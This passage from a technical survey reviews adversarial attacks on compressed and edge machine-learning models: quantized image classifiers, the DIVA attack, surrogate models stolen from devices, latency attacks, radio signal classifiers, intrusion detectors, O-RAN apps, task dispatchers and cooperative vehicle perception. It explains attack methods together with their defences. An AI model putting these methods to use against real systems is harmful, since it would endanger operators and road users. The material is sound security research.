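| Costa and Pinto | Ordinary training, Square Attack run on each model | 6.1% | 82.3% (8 bits) |
| Costa and Pinto | Ordinary training, Square Attack run on the full-precision model only | 6.1% | 29.9% (8 bits) |
| Costa and Pinto | Ordinary training, AutoAttack run on the full-precision model only | 7.1% | 9.8% (8 bits) |
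| Li and colleagues | Ordinary training, PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% (8 bits) |
| Li and colleagues | Training on attacked images, PGD | 46.4% | 46.6% (8 bits), 47.8% (4 bits) |

Lin and colleagues traced the harm to changes growing as they pass through the network. After the first layer, rounding activations to 3 bits reduced the difference between an altered image and its original when the budget was small, but increased it when the budget exceeded about 3 brightness steps. Each further layer magnified the difference, pushing more values across rounding thresholds. Lin and colleagues added a training penalty to discourage this magnification. With it, a 5-bit network kept 51.8% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 49.1% for its full-precision counterpart. FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate how well the networks would resist a stronger one.

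Costa and Pinto's figure of 82.3% mostly reflects the attack's failure to make progress, rather than strong protection. The Square Attack is a random search that changes square blocks of pixels. On an 8-bit model, many small changes disappear in the rounding, so the attacker sees no progress. When Costa and Pinto ran the attack on the full-precision model and tested the altered images on the 8-bit one, accuracy dropped to 29.9%. The rounding problem, known as gradient masking, also affects attacks that estimate gradients. Using small test changes, they found that 88% of the estimated gradient values were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for the full-precision one.

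A second proposed explanation is that quantization moves the decision boundary further from typical images. One label-only attack needed a change about seven times as large to fool the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model as to fool the original. But the attack would also produce larger changes if rounding hampered its search, so this result doesn't distinguish a more distant boundary from a poorer search.

Whether an attack on the full-precision model also works on its 8-bit copy depends on how far it pushes images past the decision boundary. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, cut the original model's accuracy to 6.6% but left the copy's at 78.4%. Such a change moves an image just past the original's boundary, which may not be far enough to cross the copy's slightly different one. AutoAttack uses its whole perturbation budget and pushes images well past both boundaries.

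Li and colleagues show that quantization's effect on robustness depends on the attack's strength. With ordinary training, their quantized networks resisted weak attacks better as the number of bits fell. Against an attack with a budget of 1 brightness step, rounding activations to 2 bits raised robust accuracy by 33 percentage points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7. At 8 steps, every version without special training had almost no accuracy left, so quantization made no practical difference.

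In one study, a network hardened by training on attacked images kept its robustness when researchers only rounded it to fewer bits. The paper's text describes a decline with fewer bits, but its results show a slight rise. When the researchers retrained the hardened network on ordinary images during quantization, robust accuracy fell from 46.4% to 0.03% at 8 bits. It also fell to 0.0% after the same retraining without rounding, so the ordinary images caused the loss. A manufacturer could easily make this mistake because the retraining also raised accuracy on unaltered images from about 77% to 90%. Continuing to train on attacked images avoided the loss but took roughly seven times as long.

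*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on attacked images are especially vulnerable to errors from quantization, which Li and colleagues did not see at 4 to 8 bits. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites earlier findings that robustness does not steadily rise or fall with the number of bits, and that quantization stops affecting it at some attack strength. These findings give a manufacturer no good reason to count 8-bit rounding as a defence, and little reason to fear it if the original network was robust and compression preserved its training on attacked images.

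### DIVA: fooling only the compressed model

All of these studies asked whether compression makes a model easier or harder to fool. Hao and colleagues asked whether an attacker could fool the compressed model while the original still gave the right answer. Their attack, DIVA (differential evasive attack), looks for a change within the budget that maximises

P_original(y | x′) − c · P_compressed(y | x′)

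Here x′ is the altered image, y is its correct label, and each P is the probability that a model assigns to that label. The first term favours changes that keep this probability high in the original model, and the second favours changes that lower it in the compressed model. A larger *c* puts more weight on fooling the compressed model. The attacker maximises this difference with PGD, computing the gradient through both models at every step.

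In one example, the original model and its compressed version both recognised a photo of a pineapple. After the DIVA attack altered the photo imperceptibly, the original was still 76% confident that it showed a pineapple, while the compressed model was 79% confident that it showed a cairn, a pile of stones.

Hao and colleagues tested ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 on 3,000 photographs that both the original and compressed versions of each network had classified correctly. The attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ran for 20 steps. They counted an attack as successful only when the compressed version was wrong and the original was still right.

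| Attack | What the attacker has | Success across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD aimed at the compressed model | Compressed model | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | Compressed model and a surrogate for the original | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Surrogates for both | 30.3–77.2% |

PGD fools the compressed model more often than DIVA does, 98.4–98.7% of the time compared with 95.1–97.0%, but it often fools the original too. Having to leave the original unfooled therefore lowers the attacker's success rate only slightly. DIVA probably succeeds so often because the small differences between the two models add up over thousands of pixels, just as the small changes did in the linear model. Pruning leaves larger differences, and DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on pruned networks.

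The researchers also tested DIVA on a face recognition model trained on 150 people. The original model was 99.4% accurate, and its 8-bit version, converted to run on a phone-type processor, was 99.0% accurate. DIVA succeeded on 98% of test images. The researchers had much less control when they tried to make the model report a particular person. Across ten people, they could steer each person's face to an average of 8.3 of the 150 identities.

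The attack matters because manufacturers may miss it when they investigate errors. Facebook estimated that its models ran on over 2,000 different chips, which can require thousands of compressed versions of one model. According to Hao and colleagues, operators therefore usually validate and debug with the original only. If drivers complain that the roadworks camera misread a sign, an engineer may run the stored picture through the original, get the right answer, and blame the lens or the weather.

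A company that sells one type of camera can avoid this by testing the stored picture on the exact version of the model that the camera runs. Comparing the two models' outputs could also expose the attack. Their confidence in the right answer differed by 7.9 percentage points on average for unaltered images, and by 57 to 72 points under DIVA. An operator who looked for large confidence gaps as well as different labels should notice most of these inputs.

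Training the models on attacked images made DIVA much less stealthy. Against a ResNet50 hardened this way and its quantized version, DIVA succeeded only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for PGD. The quantized model still classified only about 22% of images correctly under either attack. The two models mostly failed together, so the camera would still make errors, but the operator would see them.

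All of these tests used digital images. A sticker that fooled only the compressed model would also have to leave the original model's predictions correct from every distance and angle. Hao and colleagues did not test whether a sticker could do this.

### Building a surrogate from a device

DIVA's second-best results required only the compressed model, which an attacker can get far more easily than the original on a company server. If a device's storage is unprotected, the attacker can copy the model from it, including each layer's integers and their scales and offsets. According to Hao and colleagues, that is enough to rebuild, with no loss of accuracy, a version that attackers can calculate gradients through. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can calculate gradients as if the rounding steps weren't there, as Lin and colleagues did in their tests.

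Hao and colleagues also imitated the original model by reversing the usual direction of distillation. They used the compressed model as the teacher and trained a full-precision student to match it, using 12,811 photographs that the manufacturer had not used. The student then replaced the original in DIVA's objective.

An attacker who can't read a device's storage can still train a surrogate model on the device's answers. Shafique and colleagues also list measuring a device's physical behaviour and intruding into its hardware as ways to steal a model. Encrypting the storage therefore stops the simplest copying but not these other attacks.

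An attacker can use one surrogate against every device running the same model, so a surrogate is more dangerous than tampering with the memory of a single device. Hao and colleagues note that a checksum can reveal memory tampering.

### The TinyML test of June 2026

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested the surrogate route on models for cheap microcontrollers. They used two image models from MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for very small devices. One sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other performs the Visual Wake Words task, deciding whether a picture contains a person.

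The attacker in this study has temporary access to the device, bypasses its camera and feeds it 50,000 images. They know nothing of the model's weights or design and see only its final labels, for instance by watching an output pin. They use these labels to train a much larger surrogate network. The surrogates matched the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's labels on about 83% of images, and the person detector's on 79–82%. The attacker then runs FGSM and PGD on a surrogate with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and gives the altered images to the target model.

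| Task | Attack | 8-bit model, before → after | Full-precision model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.3% → 50.0% | 84.8% → 51.1% |
| Person or no person | PGD | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
| Person or no person | FGSM | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |

The attacker needs physical access only briefly. At the camera sensor's limit of 30 images a second, 50,000 queries take 28 minutes, and the researchers' estimates for CIFAR-10 range from half an hour on the fastest of three boards to 3.4 hours on the slowest. After that, the attacker can alter as many images as they like without touching the device. The Square Attack needs new queries for every image, and its faster version would have taken between 9.3 and 67.8 hours. It also needs confidence scores, which such devices rarely output.

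Huckelberry and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of 8-bit and full-precision models by nearly the same amount, which doesn't support their conclusion that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. They base that conclusion on CIFAR-10 results in which their attack beat the Square Attack and a gradient-estimating attack on the 8-bit model but lost to them on the full-precision one. The difference arises because gradient masking makes the other attacks do badly on the 8-bit model. The comparison is also uneven, since they took the figures for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who used separately trained models and, for one version of the Square Attack, about a third of the budget.

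The study does provide good evidence that 8-bit rounding offers no real protection against an attacker who has a surrogate model. Like Costa and Pinto's own AutoAttack result, it also casts doubt on their conclusion that attacks transfer poorly to quantized models.

The person detector held up much better. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, an image has to be changed more before the model misclassifies it. Their surrogates were also only about 70–72% accurate on this task, compared with about 86% for the target, so a better surrogate might do more damage. On the other hand, they queried the device with images from the target model's training set, while a real attacker would often have only similar images. They suggest stickers that hide cars from parking cameras as a possible use, but they tested only digital changes.

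### Inputs that slow a model down

A small device can also fail by answering too late. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres a second, so a correct warning about a stopped lorry may be useless if it arrives a second late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that increase a model's computing time or energy use. Some of these attacks leave the model's answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks only whether the labels are right would miss them.

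Object detectors are a natural target for attacks that add computation. They usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and a filter called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 5,000 boxes require about 12.5 million. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes a single pattern that can be added to many images to create thousands of extra "phantom" boxes while the detector still finds the real objects.

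*Overload* (2023) studied this kind of attack on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for edge devices. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that attacks on a newer board, the Jetson Orin NX, cut a detector's speed to 13 frames a second, and that training the detector to suppress phantom objects brought it back up to 43. Edge-TSR has only about five milliseconds to spare per frame, so even a modest slowdown would make it fall behind.

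Some newer detectors avoid the problem by not using the filter. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) notes that the filter makes processing time vary from frame to frame even without an attack, and that YOLO26 removes it. Replacing the detector on devices already in the field may be difficult, though, because other software on them may depend on the old design.

Attackers can also try to increase the computation in other models. Some networks stop early on easy images, so an attacker can try to make every image look hard. A vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time, so an input that provokes a very long answer can occupy the device until the answer reaches a length limit. On a battery-powered sensor, the extra computation also drains the battery.

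Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the input to a computationally heavy step, since limiting only its output doesn't reduce the computation. A detector that passes at most 100 boxes to its filter never needs more than 4,950 comparisons. But if phantom boxes score higher than real ones, they could fill the quota and cause the detector to miss a lorry instead of just slowing down. The limit therefore has to suit the busiest scene the camera should handle. The system also needs a rule for late results, because treating a missing result as an empty road would give the attacker what they want, whereas reporting a fault lets the traffic centre respond.

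## Models that read radio signals and network traffic

The roadworks camera sends its alerts through a gateway and perhaps a cellular link, and machine-learning models may be running at both points. A model on the gateway can check the traffic for signs of intrusion. Models at the edge of the cellular network detect interference, steer devices between cells and assign computing tasks to servers. An attacker has to change radio waves, packets or the measurements a controller collects to fool these models, and a change that works on a recorded file may be impossible to send.

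### Classifying radio signals

A radio transmitter sends data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a wave, and each scheme for doing so is called a modulation. One common scheme, QPSK, uses four phases, each standing for two bits. A receiver that doesn't know which modulation a transmitter is using can run a neural network to identify it from the signal. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) gives spectrum monitoring and military eavesdropping as uses for this.

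Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that distinguishes 11 types of modulation. Each input was a recording of 128 samples, with two numbers per sample to capture the wave's strength and phase. For each of the ten wrong labels, they calculated a gradient towards that label and searched for the weakest signal in that direction that changed the network's answer. They then used the weakest of these signals.

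When the attacker's signal was as strong as the background noise, which any receiver has to tolerate, the network misclassified every signal at all three noise levels plotted. If the wanted signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the attacker needs only a tenth of the wanted signal's power.

This attack needs the exact signal in advance, so Sadeghi and Larsson also computed one fixed pattern to add to any signal. At a tenth of the signal's power, the pattern halved the network's accuracy. It did far more damage than the random noise an ordinary jammer sends at the same power. The linear model described earlier would predict a large gap, because a chosen change to 256 inputs moves the score 16 times as far as a typical random one. The pattern worked nearly as well when they computed it on a surrogate with a different design and shifted it randomly in time, so the attacker didn't need to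 know when the signal started.

However, they added the pattern directly to the receiver's input, as though nothing happened to it between the attacker's antenna and the receiver.

### What the channel does to an attack

A radio wave fades with distance and bounces off buildings, and the reflections add up differently at each place. Engineers call the combined effect the channel. With an attacker present, the receiver gets

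r = H_t x + H_a δ + n

where x is the wanted signal, δ is the attacker's signal and n is noise. H_t is the channel from the transmitter and H_a the channel from the attacker. Each multiplies the strength of every sample and rotates its phase.

An attacker may calculate that a small push in a certain phase will lower the score of the correct label, but if the channel rotates that push by 180 degrees, it will raise the score instead. If the rotations vary randomly from sample to sample, the effects of the pushes mostly cancel, as they do when a camera sees a printed pattern one pixel out of place.

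Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, repeated the attack on the same network with a simulated urban channel. At low power, the original version had almost no effect. Dividing the attack signal by the channel makes it arrive in the intended form but wastes power. If one sample arrives at full strength and another at a tenth, the attacker has to send the second ten times as strongly, which uses nearly the whole power budget.

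Kim and colleagues' method corrects for the channel's phase shift and puts more power into the samples that the channel weakens least. If a linear score weights two samples equally and their channel gains are 1 and 0.1, this method moves the score about five times as far as dividing by the channel does with the same total power. In their simulations, a version that aimed for any wrong label was the strongest attack at most power levels. They then removed the attacker's knowledge one piece at a time.

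| What the attacker knows | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|
| Model and exact signal, but not the channel | Almost none at low power |
| Model, exact signal and exact channel | Strongest attack at most power levels |
| Model, exact channel and 40 signals recorded earlier | Stronger than the other attacks with limited knowledge, and than dividing by the channel |
| Model and typical behaviour of the channel | Weaker than with the exact channel |
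| Surrogate with the target's design but other training data | About the same as knowing only the channel's typical behaviour |
| Surrogate of a different design | At high power, about the same as ignoring the channel |

The last row qualifies the 2018 result, in which attacks built on a surrogate of a different design worked about as well as attacks built on the model itself. Knowing the channel seems to matter more than knowing the exact signal. The channel is also hard to learn, because a receiver that only listens sends out nothing the attacker could measure.

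An attack computed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. A defender could therefore place several receivers apart and compare their outputs. But Kim and colleagues also computed a single signal that fooled two receivers at once, though computing it required knowing both channels.

The channel is much less of an obstacle if the attacker is the transmitter. The sender adds a small perturbation to their own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. The receiver gets H_t(x + δ) + n, so the channel changes the signal and the perturbation in the same way. The sender still has to keep the perturbation weak enough for the intended recipient to decode the message.

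An outside attacker also has a timing problem, because a perturbation made for a particular signal has to be ready before that signal arrives. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested fixed patterns, which are ready in advance, over a real radio link. A separate transmitter can send them without synchronising with the wanted signal. But *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) points out that a receiver can estimate a fixed pattern, for example from the known pilot signals that many systems send for calibration, and subtract it. The attacker would then have to keep changing the pattern, and its phase on arrival would still be random.

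### Defending a radio classifier

Kim and colleagues defended their network with randomised smoothing, adding random noise to the training signals so that the network learned to ignore small changes. Slight noise improved accuracy at every attack strength. Stronger noise helped against strong attacks but made the network more vulnerable to weak ones. Training on more noisy copies of each signal also helped but took longer.

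The receiver can use the same idea by making 20 noisy copies of an incoming signal, classifying each, and accepting the most common label only if the vote is clear. For one attacked signal, 14 copies got the correct label and 6 got the attacker's. The receiver gave no answer, because accepting a label at 95% confidence requires at least 15 of the 20 votes. For another, all 20 copies got the correct label. This method takes 20 times as much classification for every signal, which may be too much for a battery-powered sensor. An attacker who only wants to stop the receiver from identifying signals may also succeed by causing it to give no answer.

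*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) uses neural rejection, which lets the classifier refuse to answer. It combines this with noisy training signals and softened training labels, which discourage overconfidence. Under attack, the combination was more accurate than an undefended network and than defences without those two additions.

Low-power receivers need a defence that takes less computation. The 2025 work on IoT devices uses distillation, described in the previous section, to transfer a larger network's resistance to attack to a small one. Most of the extra computation then happens during training, which the manufacturer does once on larger machines.

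### Traffic that an attacker can actually send

An intrusion detector at a gateway usually works from summaries of traffic rather than raw packets. Software groups the packets of one connection into a flow and lists its features, such as its duration, the number of packets and the average packet size. A classifier then uses these features to estimate how likely the flow is to be malicious.

Many published attacks change only the list of features. These feature-space attacks look for the features f that minimise C(f), where C is the classifier's estimate that the flow is malicious. But an attacker outside the gateway can't edit that list. They can only change the traffic t, from which the gateway's software E extracts the features, so they have to minimise C(E(t)). Researchers call this a problem-space attack. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*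 (2021) illustrates the difference with a flow's duration. A feature-space attacker can increase the duration by changing a number, but a problem-space attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it communicates more slowly. The paper also notes that a real feature-space attack would require control of the software that extracts the features, and an attacker with that much control would hardly need an adversarial example.

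Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out the general theory in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). According to a recent summary in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), they identified four kinds of constraint, which apply to network traffic roughly as follows:

- *Available transformations.* The attacker can delay packets, pad them or send extra ones, but can't take back a packet or shorten the other side's replies.
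- *Preserved semantics.* The connection must still work and the attack must still do its damage.
- *Robustness to preprocessing.* The change must survive whatever the gateway does before classification, such as discarding malformed packets.
- *Plausibility.* The result must not look odd to a person or a simple rule that checks it.

Pierazzi and colleagues also described side-effect features, which change whether or not the attacker wants them to. Suppose a malicious flow has 10 packets totalling 1,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds, and the classifier would accept it if it lasted 10 seconds with its other features unchanged. The attacker can add 8 seconds of delay, but the data rate then falls from 500 to 100 bytes a second. Padding the packets to restore the rate adds 4,000 bytes and raises the average packet size from 100 to 500 bytes. Sending 40 more packets of the original size restores the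 rate and keeps the average size, but increases the packet count from 10 to 50. No real flow can last 10 seconds and keep all the other features unchanged, because the data rate is the total bytes divided by the duration. Feature-space success rates therefore systematically overestimate what an attacker can achieve.

Tests that alter only a detector's input features provide very different evidence from tests that alter the traffic itself. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), describes a feature-only attack that produced a list of statistics the detector would accept, but its designers did not explain how to generate a malicious stream with those statistics. The attack shows that the classifier has a weakness, but not whether any real traffic could exploit it. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based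 Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) alters the traffic and lets the detector's own software extract the features, so a successful attack corresponds to packets that someone could send. The attacker doesn't know the model's parameters and can add only limited traffic and delay.

Even a traffic-level test can overstate the threat if nobody checks that the modified attack still works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) found this check missing from existing studies. A port scan slowed enough to evade detection may still find every open port, but a packet flood slowed to the same degree no longer overwhelms its target.

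Newer attacks need no queries to the detector. DiffuPac, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews, places malicious packets among genuine ones and uses a generative model to reshape the malicious ones until they blend in. ETA uses surrogate models to find features that matter to many kinds of detector, and stays within the limits on real traffic. Both need training data that resembles the victim's network traffic. Such data could be hard to get for an industrial gateway, because outsiders rarely see its normal traffic, but an attacker who has already taken over one device on the network can record some of it.

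*A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by how far an attacker could change it in real traffic, so that a detector can rely on those that are hard to change. An attacker can easily alter a flow's duration and packet size by adding delay and padding, but the size of the server's replies should be harder to alter. This defence doesn't increase computation on the gateway and may reduce it. The detector will probably be less accurate against ordinary attacks, because easily altered features may still be useful when nobody is altering them.

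### Applications that control a cellular network

A radio access network is the part of a cellular network that connects phones and other devices by radio. Operators have traditionally bought it as a closed product. The O-RAN Alliance is standardising an open version, in which different suppliers' parts work together and a controller runs small applications called xApps. According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), such applications use machine learning on the network's performance measurements to save energy, detect anomalies and interference, and schedule resources.

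O-RAN's openness gives attackers a new place to attack from. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) describes a controller running an xApp that classifies interference, while a malicious xApp from another supplier slightly alters the classifier's input. The attacker doesn't have to transmit anything, so the attack isn't constrained by the radio channel or the limits on real traffic.

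*Rogue Cell* (2025) summarises a testbed experiment of this kind, in which small FGSM and PGD perturbations drastically reduced an interference classifier's accuracy. The network's capacity fell and it lost more bits. These network measurements are more informative than accuracy alone, because a wrong label affects customers only if the controller acts on it. For example, if the controller responds to interference by switching to a slower but more reliable modulation, a false report of interference slows a good link.

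An attacker with this much access may have little reason to use small perturbations. An xApp that can rewrite another's input could replace it with invented measurements, and a subtle change helps only if someone checks the data. An attacker outside the controller, such as a phone, can influence the measurements only through its own behaviour on the network and faces constraints like those on network traffic. *Rogue Cell* considers a cell that the operator can't trust and that exploits an xApp for traffic steering, the choice of which cell serves each device. This is a more plausible position for an attacker in a network built from many suppliers' equipment, because a cell takes part in the network legitimately.

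Researchers have tried two ways of hardening the models. One study reviewed in *Rogue Cell* retrained a connection-management xApp on attacked inputs. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), by Chiejina and colleagues, examines attacks on xApps and uses distillation in its defence. Distillation suits a controller that has to respond in near real time, because the finished model takes no longer to run. But it can hide gradients, much as 8-bit rounding does, so it needs testing with adaptive attacks.

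Limiting access to the data would address the malicious xApp more directly. The 2025 study of black-box attacks cites earlier calls for stronger authentication, authorisation and access control. If the controller let only the component that measures interference write the measurements, a malicious xApp could read them but not change them. This would not stop a cell from reporting false measurements.

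### Assigning tasks to edge servers

Devices with little computing power can pass work to nearby servers, and a program called a dispatcher decides which server gets each task. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a simulated attack on a dispatcher that uses k-means, a simple method for grouping similar items.

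Each request consists of five numbers: the amount of computation, the number of read and write operations, the size of the data, the longest acceptable delay and the highest acceptable rate of lost packets. The dispatcher groups past requests into clusters, each represented by its average, or centroid, and assigns a suitable virtual machine to each cluster. It sends each new request to the cluster with the nearest centroid, and periodically regroups old and new requests.

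The attacker first sends fake requests and looks for two that are nearly identical but end up in different clusters, because the boundary must run between them. Next, they use PGD to alter other users' requests slightly, so that demanding tasks cross a boundary into a cluster with a weaker machine. Suppose two clusters differ only in computation, with centroids at 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the boundary is at 0.4. A request at 0.42 goes to the stronger machine, but if the attacker lowers it to 0.39, it goes to the weaker one. Finally, the dispatcher includes the altered requests when it regroups, which moves the centroids and so poisons the model as well.

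Salmi and Bogucka measured how much of the machines' capacity was in use and how many tasks were dropped, counting a task as dropped if it finished late or lost more packets than the user would accept. When the dispatcher used 90% of capacity, it dropped 45% of tasks, so they chose a more cautious setting.

| Situation | Capacity in use | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 6% |
| Attack | 100% | 38% |
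| Attack, after training on altered requests | About 98% of the level without an attack | 6% |

An operator who monitored only capacity might even welcome the attack at first, since every machine would be busy.

The defence was adversarial training, in which the system learns to keep a request in its correct cluster after a small change. Salmi and Bogucka give the added time as

total time = N × t_c + N × K × t_g

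where N is the number of altered requests used in training, K is the number of PGD steps for each, t_c is the time for one classification and t_g the time for one gradient calculation. With 1,000 altered requests and 10 steps, that is 1,000 classifications and 10,000 gradient calculations. The work also grows with the number of clusters. With three levels for each of the five numbers, as in their simulation, there can be 243. They propose dividing the work among the servers. The cost would probably recur whenever the dispatcher regroups its requests, and it would fall on the servers whose capacity the system is supposed to save.

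The defence is probably weaker than the complete recovery suggests, because it was trained using PGD with the same limit on changes, 0.04, as the attack used to test it. Salmi and Bogucka also acknowledge that their simulated requests made the attack easier. The requests were spread evenly and the clusters lay close together, so many requests were near a boundary. Real workloads with clearly separate groups should be harder to attack.

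The attacker must also be able to alter other people's requests on their way to the dispatcher. If each device signed its requests, the dispatcher could reject altered ones using far fewer resources than retraining. A hijacked device could still sign false requests of its own, and enough of those could shift the centroids for everyone.

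## Machines that act on data from other machines

The attack on the dispatcher changed where a task ran. When machines share the work of perception, a false message can also change what a model detects. The roadworks camera might run only the first layers of its network and send the result to the traffic centre, which runs the rest. Or it might send its data to approaching cars, which combine it with data from their own sensors. Either way, one machine's output becomes another model's input, and an attacker can alter it without tampering with a sign or a sensor.

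### Splitting one model between two machines

Split inference runs the first layers of a neural network on the device and the rest on a larger machine. The device sends the output of its last layer, a grid of numbers called a feature map. Designers often add a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, just before the split to make this message smaller.

If *g* is the part of the model on the device and *f* the remote part, the output for an image *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). An attacker at the roadside looks for a change δ to the image that makes *f*(*g*(*x* + δ)) differ from *f*(*g*(*x*)). An attacker on the network link can intercept the feature map *g*(*x*) and look for a change δ to it that makes *f*(*g*(*x*) + δ) differ from *f*(*g*(*x*)). This attacker needs only *f* to calculate gradients.

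Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, ran the same attacks on images and on feature maps. They used 1,000 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. The table shows the share that two networks misclassified under the PGD attack when split after the first, third or last of five blocks of layers.

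| Network | Budget | Attack on the image | Features after block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

The features were harder to attack than the image, and deeper features were harder still. But at the larger budget, about four brightness steps, this advantage almost disappeared for early and middle splits. A late split kept the advantage, but it puts most of the computation back on the device.

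The comparison probably makes the features look more robust than they are. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, while feature values have no fixed range, so a change of 0.015 may be large in one layer and trivial in another. Like the malicious xApp in a cellular controller, an attacker on the link could also ignore the budget and replace the whole message, for instance with the features of an empty road.

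A bottleneck that narrowed ResNet152's features to 12 channels made attacks less successful and lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 77.5%. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.0% and the network was generally easier to attack than with 12.

*What Your Features Reveal* (2025) presents an attack on split inference that aims to rebuild the image from the features. Split inference also has a reputation for protecting privacy, because the image never leaves the device. The attack needs no access to the model's parameters, and fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features are enough to train it.

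Encrypting and authenticating the link would keep outsiders out. As with the dispatcher's requests, it would not stop an authenticated machine from sending false data, which is the main problem when vehicles cooperate.

### What vehicles share

In cooperative perception, vehicles or roadside units combine their sensor data, so a car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. They can share data at three levels.

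| What they share | Advantage and cost | What a dishonest participant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as LiDAR points (early fusion) | Usually the most accurate, but the most data to send | Edit the points to draw a car that isn't there or cover one that is |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | Nearly as useful, with less to send | Change the values so that the receiver's network finds or misses an object |
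| Detected objects (late fusion) | Very little to send, but less accurate | Report an invented object, though deleting one that others report is hard |

Communication standards for vehicles include checks on a message's sender and integrity, but these don't catch a dishonest participant who alters the data before signing it. This attacker edits the data in software and so doesn't have to aim a laser at a moving sensor. When participants share features, the attacker normally has the model too, because every participant needs a compatible one.

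### Small changes to shared features

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, tested attacks at the middle level. One of their two settings used LiDAR recordings from self-driving cars to simulate what other nearby vehicles would have seen. An attacking vehicle could change each feature value it sent by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size did not affect detection, but changes calculated with gradients cut the receiver's average precision from 82.2 to 7.6 out of 100 when only two vehicles took part.

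Larger groups were harmed less by a single attacker but were still vulnerable to several. In the table, "together" means the attackers calculated their changes jointly, and "separately" means each assumed the others were honest.

| Vehicles in total | No attacker | One | Two, separately | Two, together | Three, separately | Three, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 39.0 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 12.1 |
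| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 35.1 |

Adding honest vehicles weakens an attack because the receiver averages the messages. If one of two vehicles changes its value by 0.1, a plain average moves by 0.05, but if one of six does so, the average moves by only 0.017. Replacing the average with a median, the middle value, helps further. If four vehicles send 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for the same spot and an attacker sends 5, the average is 1.2 but the median is 0.3. With six vehicles and one attacker, a median raised the score from 76.2 to 86.3. Without an attack, it lowered the score from 92.9 to 90.8 because a median discards information. For example, if only one vehicle can see the pedestrian behind the lorry, the median discards its value as an outlier.

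Training on attacked messages worked better as long as it matched the threat. A four-vehicle system trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one attacker but 75.3 against three. Training against three attackers raised the latter score to 88.5 and barely lowered the score when there was no attack.

Attackers without access to the model did much worse. With two vehicles, an attack prepared on an ordinary surrogate model lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks trained for the same task can arrange their features quite differently, so a change designed for one may have little effect on the other. Tu and colleagues lowered the score to 72.5 by training the surrogate to produce features resembling intercepted messages.

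### Inventing and hiding cars

An attacker who fills the road with false detections is easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, reproduced the 2021 attack and found that it created 56 false objects per frame on average, some of them off the road. It made a car appear at a chosen location in only 22% of cases and made one disappear in 14%. They therefore designed attacks that change one chosen location and leave the rest of the scene almost untouched.

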